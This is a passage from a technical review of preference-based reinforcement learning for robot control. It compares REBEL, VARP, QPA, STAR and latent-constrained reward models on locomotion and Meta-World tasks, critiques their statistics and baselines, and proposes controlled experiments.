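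Singh and colleagues also plot the performance of an agent trained on labels from the hidden reward as an upper bound, and *VARP* closes much of the gap to it. But Wang and colleagues had already found that vision-language labels did better than the hidden reward at sweeping a cube into a hole, so this is not a true upper bound for that task.

The absolute scores also depend on the set-up. The arm starts in a random position, which may be outside the camera's view, and the plots stop at about 700,000 steps. The baseline might catch up after that, in which case the advantage would be faster learning.

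### A misalignment measure without a definition

Singh and colleagues report that the term reduced a misalignment metric, which they do not define, from 0.35 to 0.15, and conclude that the term prevents reward hacking. The caption of the Meta-World plots with the scripted teacher describes a comparison between the reward model's predictions and the true preferences, but the axes show episode reward against training steps.

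The figure could plausibly be the share of pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, which would mean its accuracy rose from 65% to 85%. That would be a substantial improvement, although 65% would be a surprisingly low starting point with an error-free teacher. If the measurement instead came from the runs with GPT-4o, the sketches could explain most of the improvement, since they reduced the label error for near-identical end states from 0.32 to 0.16.

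The metric might also be an average difference between learned and true rewards, in which case the regularisation term could improve the metric without improving the reward. Suppose a walker's true reward averages 0.9 per step and its learned reward averages 0.55. Adding 0.2 to every learned reward reduces the difference from 0.35 to 0.15 without changing the rankings or the behaviour that the reward favours.

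Even on the most favourable reading, the control experiments would not establish that reward hacking had stopped. In the planning experiments of Bakshi and Bose, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high while true return collapsed. A direct test would plot the same agent's learned and true returns. When an agent hacks the reward, its learned return rises while its true return falls, so a regulariser that prevents hacking should keep the two curves moving together. Singh and colleagues write that agents without the regularisation term can discover "undesirable shortcuts", but they do not describe any.

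Plots of the return would also not show faults that the hidden reward encourages, such as the walker's one-legged gait. A modest number of human comparisons between trained REBEL and PEBBLE agents would test for these faults.

### What three runs can establish

Reinforcement-learning results vary a lot between runs with different random seeds. Let s be the standard deviation of the final return between runs, the same for both methods. With three runs each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

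s √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.82 s.

With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side, or 2.27 times s. If s is 100, the interval for a difference of 400 runs from 173 to 627. A gap as large as the one in December 2023 would be distinguishable from zero if s is below about 176. A gain of 20–30% on a baseline of 500 is a difference of 100 to 150. To distinguish that from zero, s would have to be below 44 for the smallest gain and below 66 for the largest.

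The runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation s. If three runs have a standard deviation of 100, the 95% interval for the true value extends from 52 to about 630. The shaded bands in the *REBEL* plots show such standard deviations. When two bands just touch, the means differ by 2s, which gives a p-value of 0.07 with three runs per method. Bands that barely separate are therefore weaker evidence of a difference than they appear.

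Results on several tasks make luck a less likely explanation. If two methods are equally good, all three runs of the first will beat all three runs of the second one time in 20. If the tasks are independent, the chance of this happening on both the walker and the cheetah is one in 400, and on four tasks it is one in 160,000. A consistent advantage across the April 2024 tasks would be hard to attribute to luck, even with three runs on each. It could still come from something that all the runs share, such as better tuning of REBEL than of PEBBLE.

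Three runs are least informative about rare failures, which matter most for reward hacking. If a method fails badly in 20% of runs, three runs will include no failure 51% of the time, and ten runs will include none 11% of the time. Three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 10% would take 29 runs without a failure.

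Each method needs about 11 runs to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 125 between two averages when s = 100. *B-Pref* (Lee et al.) and *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu et al.) used a similar number, ten. Testing two methods on the two locomotion tasks would take 44 runs in total.

### Does it have to be the agent's own behaviour?

REBEL adds a term to PEBBLE that has several effects. The term responds to the agent's current behaviour, as intended, but it also shifts the overall reward level. More runs would therefore make the difference in return more certain without identifying its cause.

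Shifting the learned reward by a constant can affect learning even though it leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. SAC's critic starts with estimates near zero. If the learned reward is around −0.5 at every step and γ = 0.99, its estimates for familiar actions fall to about −50. Estimates for untried actions may stay closer to zero, so those actions look better and the agent explores more. A reward of around +0.5 has the opposite effect, so the agent explores less. The network generalises between actions, which weakens this effect, but it might still change the result of a run for reasons unrelated to how well the reward matches the teacher's preferences.

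Two controls would test whether REBEL's advantage over PEBBLE comes from using the agent's current behaviour. One adds a constant to PEBBLE's learned rewards so that their average matches REBEL's. The other computes REBEL's regularisation term on old clips drawn at random from the replay buffer instead of the agent's latest trajectories. If either control does as well as REBEL, the advantage doesn't depend on current behaviour. An L2 penalty on the reward network would be a useful third comparison, since any regulariser might help when labels are few.

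The published baselines are too few to answer such questions. *REBEL* compares its method only with PEBBLE, with and without SURF. The obvious missing baseline is A-PARL, which uses an approximate hypergradient that REBEL is meant to replace with a term requiring less computation. A-PARL's walker, door-opening and button-pressing tests match three of the tasks in the April 2024 version of *REBEL*, and the papers share authors. A direct comparison would show how much performance, if any, REBEL loses by using its term instead. *Meta-Reward-Net*, published in 2022 with tests on similar tasks, is missing too.

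### No independent replication

All the evidence for the agent-preference term comes from one group of collaborators. Souradip Chakraborty, Anukriti Singh, Amisha Bhaskar, Pratap Tokekar and Amrit Singh Bedi co-wrote both *REBEL* and *VARP*, with one other co-author on *REBEL* and two others on *VARP*. The two papers may therefore share code, settings and tuning habits, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories. *VARP* does not cite *REBEL*, so it does not discuss why the gains differ.

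No other group seems to have repeated the experiments, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to use either method as a baseline. Such work is harder to find because an unrelated algorithm, introduced in *REBEL: Reinforcement Learning via Regressing Relative Rewards* (2024), is also called REBEL. For example, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) criticises the other REBEL, which optimises a language model in rounds and keeps it close to the previous round's policy. It argues that, over many rounds, the predicted preferences collapse onto whichever response has the higher reward. This criticism does not apply to the robot-control method.

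A replication would need little new software, because the term adds only a few lines to a PEBBLE implementation. The replicators would have to test both signs, because there is no public code. Comparing PEBBLE alone, the raising sign and the lowering sign on the walker and the cheetah would take 60 runs for one value of λ, with ten runs per version on each task. The constant-shift control would bring the total to 80.

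## Other remedies for the same failure

Several other methods address the failure of a learned reward on new behaviour without using the agent's learned return in the reward model's loss. Some change which clips the teacher labels, while others constrain the reward model or the policy. Most build on PEBBLE and use the same tasks, so comparing against them helps show how much an agent-preference term could add.

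### Labels on current behaviour

In PEBBLE, the teacher usually compares the pairs of clips on which the reward networks disagree most. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that the current policy was unlikely to produce these clips on the walker and the cheetah. The networks may disagree about behaviour that the agent has abandoned, and labels on it contribute little to the next policy update.

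Their method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), draws pairs of clips at random from the agent's latest trajectories. It uses the last 10 trajectories on locomotion tasks and the last 30 or 60 on Meta-World, while the version of PEBBLE they used draws from the last 100. A walker episode lasts 1,000 steps, so QPA shows the teacher clips that are at most about 10,000 steps old, compared with 100,000 for PEBBLE.

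In the dive example, suppose dives make up 67% of the agent's recent clips but only 10% of the clips in the larger buffer. A random pair of recent clips compares a dive with another behaviour 44% of the time, while a pair from the larger buffer does so 18% of the time. The same number of comparisons therefore provides about two and a half times as many labels that can correct the dive's reward. But if the agent comes to dive 98% of the time, only 4% of recent pairs compare a dive with another behaviour, because nearly every pair compares two dives. Sampling near the policy therefore works best while the agent's behaviour is still varied.

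QPA also changes how the agent learns. Its hybrid replay takes half of each SAC training batch from the same recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer. Hu and colleagues justify both changes with an error bound. Suppose that, averaged over the current policy's behaviour, the learned reward is wrong by ε and the critic is wrong by α about the values that this reward implies. The critic's average error against the true values is then at most

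ε/(1 − γ) + α.

With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 can add 1 to the error in value. The bound covers only actions that the policy already takes, but improving the policy requires comparing them with other actions.

The complete method also crops each labelled pair into 20 shorter ones and uses one reward network instead of three. The table gives final true returns, or success rates for the door task, with standard deviations. The teacher made no errors, and each method had five runs.

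| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC on the hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Four-legged walker, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
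| Door opening | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% ± 0 |

With 100 labels on the walker, QPA beat PEBBLE by more than four standard errors, if the ranges reflect differences between runs. With 150 labels, it led SURF by only 32. On three Meta-World tasks, it led PEBBLE by 5 to 7 percentage points, far less than the spread between runs. The evidence for QPA therefore comes from locomotion.

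Changing only the choice of clips raised PEBBLE's returns considerably on both walker tasks and the cheetah, though the full gain also needed hybrid replay. Drawing 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole buffer lowered returns. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does mix familiar with unfamiliar clips, and encourages the agent to explore behaviour near its policy that the labels do not yet cover. The two approaches are compatible because drawing from the whole buffer mostly adds old behaviour, while Zhu and colleagues look for new behaviour close to the policy.

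QPA deals with stale data but not the missing dependence. Its reward may also be harder to reuse, because McKinney and colleagues found that new agents learned badly from rewards fitted mainly to skilled behaviour.

Choosing clips can be combined with adding a term to the loss. Hu and colleagues added near-policy queries to *Meta-Reward-Net*, which also changes how the reward model trains, and this improved its results. An agent-preference term could help most after the labels run out, when QPA has no more clips to choose. The labels run out after about 200,000 steps on the walker, and on the four-legged tasks QPA's progress stalled once labelling stopped.

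### Restraining the reward model and the policy

If labels never contradict each other, the usual preference loss always improves when the gap between winner and loser grows. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, limit this gap by softening the labels:

y_smooth = (1 − ε) y + ε (1 − y),

where ε is now a margin parameter. By default it is 0.05, so a label of 1 becomes 0.95. The loss on a pair with winner σ⁺ and loser σ⁻ is then lowest when

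R(σ⁺) − R(σ⁻) = log[(1 − ε)/ε] = 2.94,

or about 0.06 per step over a 50-step clip. If the gap grows to 4.6, the predicted probability is 0.99, and the loss pulls the gap back with a force of 0.04. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers makes the loss level off as the gap grows, but never pulls the gap back.

The formula is exact only for an isolated pair. If the teacher compares a shuffle, a stride and a run in all three combinations, the gaps cannot all be 2.94. The best compromise is 2.31 between neighbours and 4.62 between the shuffle and the run.

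Softer labels keep the reward model from becoming overconfident when labels are few. They give no information about a dive that nobody has labelled.

STAR's other regulariser acts on the policy. It trains a second, conservative critic Q_c that considers only actions stored in the replay buffer. The critic's target is

r(s, a; ν) + γ β log E[ exp( Q_c(s′, a′)/β ) ],

where the average runs over stored actions a′. A small β gives nearly the value of the best stored action, and a large β gives the average. (Bai and colleagues print 1/β in front of the exponential, which would not have these limits.) This critic defines a reference policy, π̂(a | s) ∝ exp Q_c(s, a), and the agent maximises

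E[ Q(s, a) ] − μ KL(π ‖ π̂),

with the weight μ set to 0.1. The printed objective has a plus sign before the KL divergence. That would push the policy away from the reference, although the text describes pulling it closer.

Chakraborty and colleagues regularise the reward because robot control has no stable policy to stay close to. STAR addresses this by building a reference policy from the agent's own experience and updating it throughout training. But any error in the learned reward carries over to the reference policy. The conservative critic guards against overestimating actions the agent has not tried, but not against overrated behaviour already in the buffer. Once the buffer contains dives that the reward model overrates, the reference policy favours diving too.

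Bai and colleagues tested STAR in five runs per task, using a scripted teacher that made no errors. They used 100 labels for the cheetah, button pressing and window opening; 200 for the walker; 1,000 for the four-legged walker; and 4,000 for sweeping a cube into a hole. The table gives average scores as a fraction of SAC's score on the hidden reward.

| Tasks | PEBBLE | SURF | *Meta-Reward-Net* | STAR |
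|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three locomotion tasks | 0.704 | 0.550 | 0.781 | 0.881 |
| Three Meta-World tasks | 0.358 | 0.309 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| All six | 0.531 | 0.430 | 0.698 | 0.941 |

STAR's overall score is 34.8% higher than *Meta-Reward-Net*'s. A score of 1.000 means that STAR matched SAC on average, not that it succeeded every time. An ablation shows the absolute figures and how much each regulariser contributes.

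| Task | Both | Policy regulariser only | Margin only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, return | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window opening, success | 65.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 10.0% |
| Sweeping, success | 81.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 41.6% |

Each regulariser helped on all three tasks, and the policy regulariser helped more. A larger ε worked best on tasks with few labels, as one would expect if the margin prevents overfitting.

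The explanation for the policy regulariser is less certain. On the cheetah task, Bai and colleagues report that *Meta-Reward-Net* overestimated values by 25% and STAR by only 7%. They measure overestimation by comparing a critic trained on the learned reward with returns under the hidden reward. Preference comparisons don't determine the level of the learned reward, so some of the difference may come from its level or scale, and the margin directly affects the scale.

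They also tested STAR on fixed datasets with real human labels and report a 29.7% improvement over the state of the art. That figure is the gain over one baseline, IPL, averaged over the three groups of tasks. The gain over DTR, the strongest preference-based baseline on the same average, is about 4%.

Anyone who combines an agent-preference term with the margin would have to tune ε and λ together, because the two interact. In the earlier example, the agent always does A and the teacher prefers B. Without the limits on the rewards, the model's probability that A wins settles at ε + λ if the term raises the agent's reward and at ε − λ if it lowers it. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a term that raises the reward leaves B with a probability of 0.85. With the same ε, a term that lowers the reward has a finite solution only if λ is below 0.05.

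### Ensembles and a constrained latent space

Averaging several reward networks helps with stale data when the networks make different errors. If three networks give an unlabelled dive sums of 3, 0.5 and −1, the average is 0.83, well below the stride's 2. If all three have learned that faster is better, they might give it 3, 2.8 and 3.2, and averaging does not help. Bakshi and Bose list ensembles, averaging network weights and adding constraints as known ways to reduce over-optimisation. Another remedy is to make the reward deliberately pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a language model trained on such a reward performed well even far from its training data.

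PEBBLE falls short even though it already averages three networks. Adding an agent-preference term to every network would at first leave their disagreements intact, but a strong term would push all their outputs to the same limit, so they would agree for reasons unrelated to the labels.

Xue, An and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, published at the IJCAI conference in 2024, constrain the inside of each reward network. An encoder turns a state and action into a Gaussian distribution over a hidden code z, and a decoder turns a sample of z into a reward. The loss is

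L = L_pref + φ E[ KL( p(z | s, a) ‖ N(0, I) ) ],

where L_pref is the usual preference loss and N(0, I) is a fixed standard Gaussian. Xue and colleagues set φ to 100, which is very strong. Shifting the mean of one coordinate by 0.1 costs 100 × 0.1²/2 = 0.5, nearly as much as the loss of 0.69 on a pair that the model cannot tell apart. The codes for different behaviours therefore stay close together and the rewards cover a narrow range. Among the values 1, 10 and 100, they found a large φ crucial for good performance.

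This constraint is meant for unreliable teachers. The labels came from 100 scripted annotators with varying randomness and short-sightedness, and mistake rates of up to 20%. The method improved PEBBLE's performance on three locomotion and three Meta-World tasks, over five runs each. Each labelling session used 256 pairs, more than twice the total budget that Hu and colleagues allowed for the walker.

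The ensemble weights each network in proportion to the exponential of its KL divergence, on the assumption that a code far from the standard Gaussian indicates confidence. This assumption is doubtful for new behaviour because the algorithm trains the encoder on labelled clips, so nothing keeps the code for an unlabelled dive near the Gaussian. If the three networks' divergences for a dive are 0.1, 0.1 and 2, the third gets 77% of the weight, although it may just be extrapolating furthest.

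One possible fix is to calculate the KL term on the agent's latest clips as well, which requires no labels. This would also bring the agent's own trajectories into the reward model's objective, but it would pull unfamiliar behaviour towards a common code instead of directly raising or lowering its reward. The KL term would not stop an agent-preference term from shifting the overall reward level, because the decoder can add a constant to every reward without changing the codes.

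### Which results are comparable

None of these remedies needs extra labels or supplies the missing dependence. They differ more in how much computation they need and in how they would work alongside an agent-preference term.

| Remedy | Main problem addressed | Computation compared with PEBBLE | With an agent-preference term |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | Stale data | One reward network instead of three, but more cropped pairs | Compatible; the term can act after labels stop |
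| STAR's margin | Overfitting to few labels | Almost none | Tune ε and λ together |
| STAR's policy regulariser | Stale data, by keeping the policy near stored behaviour | One more critic | Compatible; it acts on the policy |
| Larger ensemble | Stale data, if errors differ | Grows with the number of networks | Compatible if outputs stay off their limits |
| Latent-space constraint | Unreliable labels | An encoder and decoder in each network | Compatible, but the reward level can drift |

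The only setting that clearly appears in the printed scores for both QPA and STAR is the cheetah with 100 labels and an error-free teacher, where QPA reached 653 and STAR 714. Their starting points were similar, as PEBBLE scored 521 in Hu and colleagues' experiments and STAR scored 492 without its regularisers. The difference of 61 between the complete methods is small, given that QPA's average alone has a standard error of about 49. The labelling schedules also differ. QPA had a session every 20,000 steps, while the listed interval for STAR is 5,000. The results therefore do not establish which method is better. Bai and colleagues cite QPA but do not include it as a baseline.

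Both papers also test the four-legged walker with 1,000 labels, but Bai and colleagues give only a learning curve and an average over the locomotion tasks. Their Meta-World tasks also differ from Hu and colleagues'. The shared baselines don't allow an indirect comparison either, because SURF beats PEBBLE on Hu and colleagues' walker but does worse than PEBBLE in STAR's averages. Xue and colleagues' results belong in a separate comparison because their teachers make mistakes.

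*PAWS* (2026) learns from weighted segments. Its success rates also cannot be compared with those of agents that collect labels as they learn, because its tests use datasets of 50 or 500 preferences and a modified Meta-World in which the agent observes a randomised goal.

Even the walker results do not allow a proper comparison for the agent-preference term. PEBBLE's return of about 500 in the *REBEL* plot lies between the 389 and 571 that Hu and colleagues measured with 100 and 150 labels. With 150 labels, QPA reached 862, close to REBEL's return of about 900. Choosing better clips might therefore achieve most of the reported gain, but confirming this would require REBEL's label budget and exact walking task.

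### The missing head-to-head

A direct experiment would vary the clip source and the reward loss in one PEBBLE implementation. The clips would come from either disagreement sampling or the agent's latest trajectories. The reward loss would have no added term, a term that raises the agent's reward, or one that lowers it. All six versions would use the same networks, replay method, error-free teacher and labelling schedule, with 100 labels each on the walker and the cheetah.

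If the term helps only with disagreement sampling, near-policy labels already provide what it adds. If it also helps with near-policy labels, the agent's trajectories are useful in the loss as well as for choosing clips. Measuring true return at 200,000 steps and again at the end would show whether the benefit appears mainly after labelling stops. STAR's margin would be a useful extra control, because it regularises the reward without using the agent's current behaviour.

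The experiment needs more runs than these papers used. If the standard deviation between runs is 150, similar to several of Hu and colleagues' results, ten runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 200. Detecting a difference of 100 with the same probability would take about 36 runs per version. Testing the six versions on two tasks would therefore take 120 runs for the larger difference or 432 for the smaller. Each method should also get the same number of tuning runs, on a task outside the comparison, because an experimenter could otherwise favour one method by tuning its settings more, whether QPA's buffer size, STAR's margin or the term's λ.
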